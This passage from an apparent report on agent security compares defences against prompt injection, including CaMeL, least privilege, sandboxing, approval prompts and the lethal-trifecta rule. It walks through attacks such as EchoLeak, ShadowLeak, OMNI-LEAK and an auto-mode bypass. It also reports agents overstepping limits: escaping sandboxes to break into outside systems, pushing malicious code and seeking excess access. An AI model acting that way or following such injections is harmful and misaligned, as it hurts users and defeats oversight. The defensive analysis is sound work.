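Labels can also spread too little. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) points out that untrusted text can affect an agent through a paraphrase, a decision or a saved memory, even if the agent never copies its words. Suppose the assistant reads a forged invoice and saves a note that Dana has changed banks. If the harness treats saved notes as trusted, the criminal's account number will carry a trusted label, and next month's payment will go to that account.

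Cai and Wen built NeuroTaint to find such connections, and tested it on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. It detected substantially more of the connections than FIDES did. However, NeuroTaint analyses records of what an agent has already done, so it could help explain a bad payment but couldn't stop it.

### Side channels

Information can also leak through channels that the labels don't cover. Costa and colleagues' guarantee for FIDES excludes the timing of actions, the size of network messages and the order in which an agent calls its tools. For example, if a program opens a supplier's payment page once for every unpaid bill, the supplier can tell from the number of visits how many bills are unpaid.

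CaMeL's use of Python adds further difficulties. An error can make a Python program jump to a different part of its code, and what the program does next can reveal what caused the error. Python programs can also inspect and change their own structure, which makes it harder to trace where data goes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a small language designed for security that has simple conditions and limits how often a loop can repeat.

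How much this matters depends on the data. Someone who learns that the user has six unpaid bills gains very little, but a single "yes" or "no" about a medical diagnosis or a planned company takeover could be very valuable.

### Who writes the labels and rules?

All these systems need somebody to decide which sources to trust and what each tool may do with data from them. CaMeL's payment rule shows how hard this is, since it was too strict about the recipient and too lax about the amount. Some requests don't contain enough detail for anyone to write a good rule. If the user asks the assistant to invite a new colleague to the channels listed in a message, nobody can name the channels until the assistant has read the message.

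Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence of its kind, but he is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies. He finds them difficult himself after two decades in application security. Overly strict rules would also tire users with approval requests.

A model can help write the rules. CaMeLoT can translate requirements from ordinary language into formal logic and prove that a program meets them. But if the model translates "pay only known suppliers" as "pay only people who have emailed before", the proof will be correct and the program will still pay a criminal who has emailed before. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that checking whether a rule matches what people meant is an open research problem.

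Labels also depend on assumptions about whom to trust. CaMeL and FIDES both treat whatever the user types as trusted. That would have been a mistake in Anthropic's exercise, where an employee pasted in an attacker's prompt without realising what it contained. The harness would have labelled the instruction to send out the cloud credentials as the user's own. A rule that let the user override secrecy would then have allowed the transfer, but a rule that always checked who may read the data would have blocked it.

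## What can permissions, isolation and human approval stop?

Unlike information-flow control, simpler measures don't need a label on every piece of data. The harness can restrict an agent's tools, run its code in isolation, limit its network access, require human approval for risky actions, or make actions reversible. These measures limit the damage whether the model followed a stranger's instructions, overstepped its permission or misread a number. They can't stop harm from actions the agent is allowed to take, and people who approve many actions soon stop checking them.

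### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its current job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies the idea to agents at five levels. For the invoice assistant, they could work like this:

- Tools: the assistant can search the mailbox and make payments, but it has no tool for deleting emails.
- Calls: it can pay only when the current step requires a payment, so "summarise Dana's invoice" never leads to one.
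- Arguments: it can pay only saved payees, and at most $2,000.
- Data: the mailbox search returns only matching emails, with card numbers removed.
- Delegation: if the assistant passes invoices to a second agent for reading, that agent gets no payment tool.

Restricting which tools an assistant can use is not enough, because an assistant with an unrestricted payment tool can send any amount to anyone. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues that ordinary software should check every transaction the model proposes against the operator's policy, even when the user has cryptographically consented to payments.

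Progent enforces rules on which tools an agent can call and with what arguments. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, the agent completed more tasks with the rules (61.3%) than without them (54.0%), presumably because fewer injections diverted it.

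That is a much smaller loss of utility than CaMeL's. Rewording an injection doesn't get past these rules, because they check the action and not the text that prompted it. But an attacker can look for a harmful action that the rules allow. If the limit is $2,000 per payment, a fake bill for $1,900 from a saved payee gets through.

Several permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one, like the three payments of $413 that avoid the $500 approval rule. A daily limit on the total would catch those. *Bounded Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to data theft by blocking dangerous combinations of actions within a session, such as reading private files and then sending a message outside. No data theft succeeded in its AgentDojo tests, but utility fell by 8.6 percentage points. The system doesn't yet check the details of single actions or track combinations across sessions, so an attacker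 could read the files in one session and send them in the next.

### Isolation and network limits

Isolation means running an agent's code in a container or virtual machine that holds only the files the job requires. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, it can't delete anything outside that container or virtual machine. A network limit restricts which outside addresses the agent can contact.

*Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, compares several defenses against one attack. In the attack, a programmer asks an agent to review a stranger's code. The code contains a comment with instructions for AI reviewers to upload a file containing the programmer's secret login key.

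| Measure | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Saved copy of the project | None, because restoring files can't take back a key |
| Approval prompt | Shows the upload command, which helps if the programmer reads it |
| Isolated files | Blocks access to the key, which is outside the project |
| Network limit | Blocks the upload to an unapproved address |

Isolation works even if the model never detects the attack. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code made Python run a planted file, and reportedly succeeded 80% of the time against "auto mode", Anthropic's automatic check on the agent's actions. Willison recounts that in a few runs Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked its command. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running such agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no login keys or cloud credentials.

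However, some credentials have to be inside the container. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) points out that malicious code in a container still threatens all the passwords, emails and files that the agents need for their work. The invoice assistant can't pay Dana without access to the bank account, so isolating it protects the user's photographs but not the money in that account.

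Network limits also help when there is no attacker. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and two hacking challenges, with the developers' cybersecurity classifiers turned off. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 opened an account on a code-sharing site and tried to persuade a real project's maintainers to accept malicious code. The agent failed, but blocking its access to the live internet would have prevented the attempt.

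Lists of approved addresses are hard to get right. Claude's chat assistant could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. This stopped a planted command from adding private data to the end of an attacker's address. But Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told visiting AI assistants to spell out their user's name by following the links. The sequence of page visits revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has opened.

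### Approval and its fatigue

With human approval, the harness shows a risky action to a person and waits for their decision. This can catch any error the person would recognise, such as a payment of $124,000 to Dana or an electricity bill the user never mentioned. It does little against a forged invoice, because few people know their suppliers' account numbers. Displaying "this account differs from the one you paid in March" would be more useful than displaying only the number.

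Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the largest body of evidence on how carefully people check an agent's requests. Users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off.

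To test whether people pay attention to permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

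Auto mode, which sends each action to a classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Anthropic sells this product, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a project set up for the study, where a bad command could not harm their own files. A developer protecting real work might read more carefully, but the rate would still have to be several times higher before approval could serve as the main defence.

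The classifier isn't a guarantee either, because 11% of the dangerous commands still get through, as Willison notes. Its value against injection is harder to judge. In tests by Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the classifier, so it had almost nothing left to stop. OpenAI's comparable reviewer made a larger difference, reducing attack success against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

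People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Some of these rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. An operator could have the invoice assistant present one list of payments for approval each Friday instead of asking at every step. The Texas slides similarly recommend letting routine, reversible work run without approval and always asking before anything leaves the computer.

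### Reversible actions

Backups, drafts and delays give people time to correct an agent's mistakes. They suit errors that somebody will soon notice, such as a deleted folder or the unrequested fixes that Opus 5 added to coding work. Discarding changes to a file can't be undone if the programmer has no saved copy, so auto mode checks for unsaved work before it lets an agent discard them.

Payments are hard to reverse, but the harness can delay them. The invoice assistant could schedule Dana's payment for the next morning and let the user cancel it overnight. The harness has to notify the user, because a planted command can make the model leave the change out of its report. The delay would not help against a convincing forgery, which the user might discover only weeks later, when Dana asks why she hasn't been paid.

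Nothing can reverse a leak. Once a stranger has read the user's bank statements, the only remaining option is to limit the consequences.

### EchoLeak

An attack called EchoLeak shows how several safeguards can fail in sequence. Its target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which the security company Aim Security had discovered:

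1. The attacker emails an employee. The email contains instructions for Copilot, but they read like a request to a human colleague, so Microsoft's injection classifier misses them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with internal files.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes an answer containing an image, with confidential data in the image's web address. A filter removes ordinary outside links, but it doesn't recognise the less common link format that the attacker has specified.
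4. The employee's app loads the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved addresses, but one of those belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any page it is given. The service passes the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

The employee did not click anything. Aim's researchers reported the flaw privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and reported no known attacks on customers.

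Most of the measures above would not have stopped this attack. Isolating code would have made no difference, because the attack ran no code. Copilot did nothing that would normally require approval, and nobody can reverse a disclosure. Giving Copilot access to fewer files would have put less data at risk, but it needed some internal files to answer the employee's question.

A stricter limit on outgoing requests would have stopped the leak. Removing the Teams service from the approved list would have blocked the automatic leak, but data could still have escaped if the employee had clicked a link in the answer. Removing every outside address that the model wrote would have prevented both leaks. Reddy and Gujral also suggest keeping emails from outside the company separate from internal files. That would break the chain at the second step, but Copilot could no longer answer questions that required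 both.

The limit has to apply where the agent's requests leave. In a related attack called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool look through a Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### Two rules of thumb

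In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft. Willison writes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the way to send data out, but that route may not look like a tool. EchoLeak used the Copilot app's image loading, which an operator who listed Copilot's tools might have overlooked.

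The invoice assistant has all three parts of the trifecta. Its mailbox contains private data and accepts email from strangers. It can't send email, but bank transfers usually carry a short message, so a planted command could make it pay a criminal one cent and put the user's bank balance in the message. Removing the message field would mostly close that channel. The same command could still redirect the $1,240, which the trifecta doesn't cover because it is a rule about stealing data.

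Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other harmful actions. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of three properties:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The invoice assistant has all three of these too, so it shouldn't run unsupervised. The operator can give up any one of them:

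| Property removed | What the assistant does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads email only from known senders | A criminal takes over Dana's email account |
| B | Works in a test account with no real money | Nothing serious, but Dana doesn't get paid |
| C | Pays only saved payees, or asks first | It pays Dana for a false bill, or the user approves a forgery |

The most practical of these is restricting payments to saved payees, as in the CaMeL example. But none of the usable options stops the assistant from misreading $1,240.00 as $124,000. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege.

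Meta allows an agent to change its combination of properties partway through a session. For example, it might research suppliers on the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal records. Starting a new session also resets the count of properties, but only if no untrusted content, such as a note saved from a stranger's email, carries over.

### Design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt this is achievable for a general-purpose agent, so they describe six ways to build more limited ones. CaMeL is based on two of them, the split between a privileged and a quarantined model and the program written in advance. The other four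 are simpler.

In the **action-selector** pattern, the model responds to the user's request by choosing from a fixed list of actions, such as "Pay Dana's latest invoice", and never sees the results. So no email can influence the choice, but the assistant can do only what its developers anticipated.

**Plan-then-execute** allows more variety. The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted and can't add to the list afterward. As with CaMeL, a planted command can still change the details of a step, such as the account number. Flexible tools weaken the pattern further. If a plan includes finding and moving files, a planted command could make the agent find confidential ones and move them to a shared drive.

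The **map-reduce** pattern suits large collections of documents. Suppose the user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice. Another part of the system then sends the files marked "yes". A malicious file can get wrongly marked as an invoice and sent, but it can't affect how the system treats the other files.

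**Context minimisation** removes text from the model's input once it is no longer needed. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's message before the model writes a reply from the results, so the instruction can't affect the price.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little by planning in advance, because strangers' emails should rarely determine which steps it takes. That holds for "pay the invoice Dana sent me" but not for requests where the plan has to change, such as "follow the steps in Dana's email".

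*Twin Agent* (2026) loosens the separation for such cases. One agent explores untrusted material and sends short hints to a second agent, which can act. Developers can choose how long the hints may be, and longer hints make the system more useful but less safe. The design kept much of the original agent's utility in tests, but it doesn't formally guarantee safety, since even a short hint can contain a malicious instruction.

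### Systems of several agents

Dividing a job among several agents seems to suit least privilege, because each agent needs only some of the tools, but it can also hide the purpose of a request from the agents that carry it out. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson et al., 2026) compared how a single agent and teams whose members had different roles, connections and memories handled harmful requests. Most of the teams were more vulnerable than the single agent.

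In one test, GPT-4o completed 10% of harmful web-browsing tasks when it worked alone. When a coordinator divided the work between two specialists with different browser tools, the team completed 38%. The single agent refused three-quarters of the requests at the planning stage, while the team refused only 40%. Each specialist received an instruction that looked harmless, such as to fill in a form. A central coordinator was the riskiest structure for web browsing but the safest for writing code.

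Newer models mostly resisted the harmful browsing tasks. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of them in any arrangement. These tests involved a malicious user rather than injection, and the teams had no dedicated safety checks. But greater capability may not help against every attack on a team. *The Capability Paradox* reports 42,000 trials in which harmful requests, disguised as specialist material, reached a manager agent through its workers' reports. Average attack success rose from 18.4% to 63.9% as the workers became more capable, possibly because more capable workers write more convincing reports.

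Access rules can also fail to protect data when one agent in a team has permissions that the attacker lacks. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent searched a company database, another sent emails and a coordinator directed both. Only privileged employees could see a table of social security numbers. An attacker without that access planted an instruction in a public table. When a privileged employee asked an ordinary question, the database agent read the instruction, retrieved the numbers and got the coordinator to have them emailed to the attacker. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, here involving three agents. The access rule worked as designed, since the request came from a privileged employee.

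Four of the five models leaked data in this setup. GPT-4.1-mini leaked data about once in every four to nine queries, and o4-mini about once in 500 at its worst. Even at that lower rate, if 100 employees each made one query a day, the chance of at least one leak within five days (500 queries) would be about 63%.

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack when it filled all three roles. But when it was the coordinator and GPT-4.1-mini filled the other two, the system leaked about once every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model paraphrased the planted instruction, so the suspicious wording never reached Claude. An email tool restricted to company addresses would have stopped this leak whichever models the system used.

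In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured several defences, separately and together, in a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 types of attack with 50 texts each, and reported the highest success rate among three models from 2024. The last column below averages over all 14 types.

| Defence | User's input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Attacks on the coordinator | Average |
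|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Monitoring of message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Filters between agents | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy give the final average as 4.2%, which doesn't quite match their figures for the four categories. Either way, the combination did far better than any single defence. Limiting tools by role helped least. It stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but it had no effect on two of the four kinds of attack, because an agent can do harm with the tools it is allowed to use.

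It is surprising that signed messages worked so well, because a signature only proves which agent sent a message, and an agent that has obeyed an injection can still sign what it writes. Paul and Nandy also developed their attack texts against the prompt instructions, not against the four defences, and warn that attackers who adapt to the defences may do better.

A defence that monitors one agent can miss an attack by two that cooperate. In coding tests reported in *ORBIT* (2026), a monitoring model reduced the success rate of a single compromised agent from 72% to 12%, but a cooperating pair still succeeded 30% of the time, the same as without the monitor. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* describes attacks that also evade checks on whether each message serves the user's goal, even when advanced models do the checking. Its alternative, ControlValve,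 determines in advance which agents may call which others and blocks every other sequence. In the company database example, a rule that no email may follow a search of the private table would stop the leak, but it would also block any legitimate email that needed the same data.

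## Should effort go into the model or the system?

Most developers and security researchers recommend defending both the model and the system. For someone deploying an agent, where to put further effort depends mainly on how much damage one failure could do. If the damage is small, a robust model with its standard safeguards is usually enough. If it is large, limits outside the model should come first, because they can often cut the damage by more than a better model would cut the failure rate.

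### Three positions

The first argument for putting the model first is that people can't write a rule for every situation in advance. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode, the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions, blocked it. In another case, somebody asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude sought a role with full control of the cloud account. A rule against public uploads would have caught the first mistake, but somebody would have had to think of it, and it would also stop programmers from publishing open-source code.

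Measured failure rates also keep falling, as they did between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Cat Wu of Anthropic's Claude Code team told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Users also weaken the rules they are given. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety checks flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode, though the two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

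OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) predicts that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, but says using one won't always be feasible or affordable. Neither company recommends relying on the model alone.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* starts from the opposite assumption, that designers shouldn't trust the model. An operating system checks each request a program makes to open a protected file, rather than assuming the program is well behaved. The paper proposes treating an agent's tool calls the same way, so that a payment rule holds whether the model was fooled, made a mistake or pursued an aim of its own. An attacker needs only one success, and repeated attempts make one more likely. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt but 5–6% of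 the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

Another advantage of rules is that tightening them has predictable effects. If an operator removes an action from the permitted list, everything that was forbidden before stays forbidden. Retraining a model does not guarantee this, as Mythos 5's uneven results in coding and web browsing showed.

Willison also puts the system first. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, about the feature's launch in March, Willison (2026) said he remained unconvinced by protections that rely on AI because they aren't deterministic. He noted that the default settings let the agent install any package a project listed, including a compromised one. Rehberger's attack beat auto mode less than three weeks after Anthropic published its test results. In response, Willison (2026) concluded in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that only a sandbox makes an agent safe when someone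 might want to attack it.

Rules fail too. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data out, but let "ping", which tests a network connection, run without it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a planted instruction made the agent read a file of secret keys and ping an address containing them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

A third position is to work on both the model and the system. In its May 2026 article on containment, Anthropic advises limiting the agent's environment first and then steering the model's behaviour. It divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows as agents gain skills and access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service,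 but by May such access was routine.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker to spot liars but also caps the refunds, because some liars will succeed. According to OpenAI, most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the model refuse. For the rest, a check called Safe Url detects when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and either asks the user whether to send it or blocks it.

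### An expected-harm calculation

How often attackers try also matters, which gives three factors:

expected harm = exposures × failure rate × damage per failure

An exposure is one occasion when an agent reads a planted command. Suppose a company runs invoice assistants for many customers. The figures below are invented to show how the factors combine.

| Situation | Exposures a year | Failure rate | Damage per failure | Expected harm a year |
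|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1% | $1,240 | $12,400 |
| Better model, 20 times the exposures | 20,000 | 0.1% | $1,240 | $24,800 |
| Better model, 5 times the exposures | 5,000 | 0.1% | $1,240 | $6,200 |
| Better model, 20 times the exposures, larger payments | 20,000 | 0.1% | $12,400 | $248,000 |
| The same, with a $500 limit on each theft | 20,000 | 0.1% | $500 | $10,000 |

In the second row, the model is ten times more reliable, yet harm doubles. If exposures grew only fivefold, harm would halve. The last row assumes that a successful attacker can't repeat the $500 payment.

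Researchers have measured failure rates much better than exposures or damage. On exposures, SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites the security company Check Point, which detected about five times as many indirect injections in May 2026 as in March. They made up nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Better detectors or new customers could explain part of the rise, and a detected injection may never have fooled an agent. On damage, the newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that tools that take actions grew from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use in 16 months. That suggests agents can do more harm, but it doesn't measure losses.

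The factors also affect one another. People give an agent more work and more access when it fails less often, so a better model can increase exposures and damage. A lower failure rate can also discourage attackers. If an attacker spends $2 on a carefully tailored email and steals $1,240 one time in a hundred, each email brings in $12.40 on average. If the attack works one time in a thousand, the average falls to $1.24 and the email is no longer worth sending. Limiting each theft to $100 would have a similar effect at the old failure rate, since the average would be $1. Neither change would deter someone who sends bulk email for a tiny fraction of a cent per message.

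*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses this kind of contest as a game in which the defender invests and the attacker then responds. It builds on Gordon and Loeb, who weigh security spending against the expected loss from a breach. It also draws on a later distinction between the spending that would deter an attacker and the spending that is best for the defender, who may do better to tolerate some attacks. In the model, finding flaws before a compromise and making repairs afterwards are separate investments. For the invoice company, testing the assistant and arranging with the bank to recall stolen payments would compete for the same budget.

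Expected harm can be low even when the worst possible loss is ruinous. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10,000, but many small companies would survive only the smaller loss. An operator in that position has reason to limit the largest possible loss even when the expected cost looks acceptable.

### How the two kinds of defence interact

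An injection that fools the model still has to get past the system's limits. As with classifiers against jailbreaks, a second defence adds less if the trick that beats the model also beats that defence. A $500 limit applies however persuasive the email was, but a second model that reads the same email may be fooled too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers got past both a model and its guard by optimising one part of the attack for each.

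A defence outside the model can still be weak. Nguyen and colleagues put ready-made safety classifiers, designed for chat, around coding agents. A selection of strong injections still succeeded about 44% of the time, compared with 58% without a defence and 14% with the prompt warnings described earlier.

*RATION* (2026) provides some direct evidence that model training and system design complement each other. It describes a system that grants an agent access according to the risk involved. Adding this system to Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection, gave further protection. The paper also reports that the model without this training more often wrote tool calls that the software couldn't read, which access rules can't fix.

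System design can also make training easier. Xiang and colleagues argue that a judge like theirs, which sees only short proposals, needs to be robust only for that narrow job. Training a model to resist every possible email is much harder.

### Do attackers adapt as fast as developers train?

Developers can test attacks on their own agents under conditions that outsiders can't match. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model used to test the company's Atlas web browser. The attacker can try an injection on a simulated agent, read the agent's private reasoning and revise the injection before finalising it. OpenAI builds the attacker from its own leading models, so it improves as they do. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to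 the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks it finds, but expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved.

Improvements can carry over to attacks that developers haven't seen. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen auto mode's classifier. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

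OpenAI says early prompt injections could be plain commands added to a Wikipedia article. As models stopped obeying these, attackers turned to social engineering. One 2025 email, written as a friendly follow-up about a company restructuring, worked against ChatGPT in 50% of tests.

In the public competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants didn't run out of weaknesses to exploit. But the models stayed the same throughout, so the result doesn't show what would happen if developers retrained them between rounds.

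None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against auto mode in testing, yet Rehberger's attack did. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%. They covered only 72 scenarios, which the testers had developed against an older model. As *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* points out, the tests didn't include Rehberger's attack. Each step of that attack looked reasonable, and the classifier judges one action at a time.

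Developers therefore seem to be getting better at stopping the kinds of attack they already look for. An attacker who invents a new kind can still use it until developers respond, and a limit outside the model can reduce the damage in the meantime.

### Does lost work cost more than the attacks?

Suppose that an agent meets an attack in a share *a* of its tasks. A finished task is worth *V*, and a successful attack costs *D*. A defence that lowers the attack success rate by *r* and the share of tasks finished by *u* is worth having if

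*a* × *r* × *D* > *u* × *V*

Running Claude Haiku 4.5 under CaMeL lowered its utility by 29.8 percentage points and its attack success rate by 1.3. If one task in 100 contains an attack and each finished task saves $5 of staff time, CaMeL pays for itself only when a successful attack costs more than about $11,500. It is therefore not worth using for an assistant that can lose only Dana's $1,240, but it could be for one that can make a $200,000 payment. For GPT-4o-mini, which attackers fooled far more often, CaMeL lowered utility by 40.4 points and attack success by 52.4, so the threshold is only about $385.

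The $5 and the attack rate of one task in 100 are assumptions, and changing either moves the thresholds in proportion. If only one task in 1,000 contains an attack, the threshold for Haiku rises to about $115,000. The comparison between the two models supports the model-first position in one respect, because a costly system defence prevents less when the model is already hard to fool.

Other system measures have much smaller drawbacks, and some save work. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write inside the project folder and denies it network access by default. Most actions inside the sandbox need no approval, so the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic. Model-based checks, such as those in auto mode, can also save time. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Those customers chose to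 use it, though, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference, and more code changes don't necessarily mean more useful software.

### Do stronger models make system defences cheaper?

A stronger model can plan better within a system's restrictions, as o1 did with FIDES. But CaMeL's performance penalty didn't shrink steadily as models improved, so how much a stronger model helps depends on the system's design.

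Stronger models could also write better rules, but somebody would still have to check that each rule matches what the user meant. Some requests have no single correct translation into a rule. For example, Xiang and colleagues note that when a user asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, even a perfect model may have to ask what that user considers urgent.

Skill at planning also helps an agent escape its sandbox. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards turned off, agents in separate sandboxes found that they shared a service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate with one another and reach the internet. While pursuing their assigned tasks, with no outside attacker involved, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

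*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident doesn't discredit containment, because the package service had far more access than it needed and let the agents bypass the network rules. That explains this escape, but good containment still takes a lot of work, because designers have to check every shared service and a more capable agent will find gaps that a weaker one would miss.

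Using well-tested components reduces that work. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software in its products held up, while a filter it had written itself failed. An attacker put hidden instructions and his own account key in a file, and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers, which Cowork had to contact, were on its approved list. The repaired filter also checks whose key the request carries.

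### Who can act?

| Who | What they control | What they usually can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and classifiers it runs with the model | The tools and data each customer connects |
| Operator | Choice of model, tools, spending limits, network access and backups | How the developer trained the model |
| User | Requests, connected accounts and approvals | Limits built into the harness |

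Training protects every customer, including careless ones, so a developer has reason to spend more on it than any one customer would. A limit set by an operator protects only one deployment, but the operator can base it on what that deployment could lose, whereas the developer doesn't know whether an invoice assistant can spend $500 or $2 million.

Model developers can't prevent some failures. In Anthropic's exercise with the pasted malicious prompt, for example, Claude Code sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing data would have prevented this, and a company's administrators can set those limits without retraining the model.

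Users differ in how much they can supervise. Most Claude Code users are programmers who can read a shell command. Anthropic didn't expect that of Cowork's users, so it runs the agent's code in a virtual machine whose limits don't depend on the user's judgement. With dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents, users decide what an agent may do without asking, but each agent also has a protected workspace and goes through a separate check before it acts (*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). For persistent agents that its own staff use, OpenAI adds trusted control software and gives each agent its own identity.

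A safeguard can still be missing because no party takes responsibility for it. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* recounts that Anthropic responded to Rehberger's report by describing auto mode as a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and isolation and network limits as the real boundary. Anthropic had just made auto mode the default for many customers, and someone who knows only that it is safer than manual approval may never set up isolation. A company that supplies both the model and the harness can prevent this by turning isolation on by default.

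Tool suppliers can also undermine a careful operator. In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a tool that offered a random fact each day. After installation, its server changed the tool's description so that the agent sent the user's WhatsApp messages to an attacker. SmarterArticles explains that the user didn't have to approve the malicious tool, because the new description made the agent misuse the WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved. An operator can reduce this risk by locking each tool to one version and reviewing changes before agents see them.

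### A low-stakes and a high-stakes assistant

An assistant that only sorts invoices into folders is low-stakes if it can't pay anyone or send messages, its display doesn't load outside links or images, and the company keeps backups. If 20,000 planted emails reach it each year, 0.1% of them work, and each misfiled invoice costs $5 to find, the expected harm is $100 a year. The operator should choose a reasonably robust model, keep the standard sandbox and spend no more. If the assistant could send data out, it would no longer be low-stakes, because its mailbox contains private invoices and bank details.

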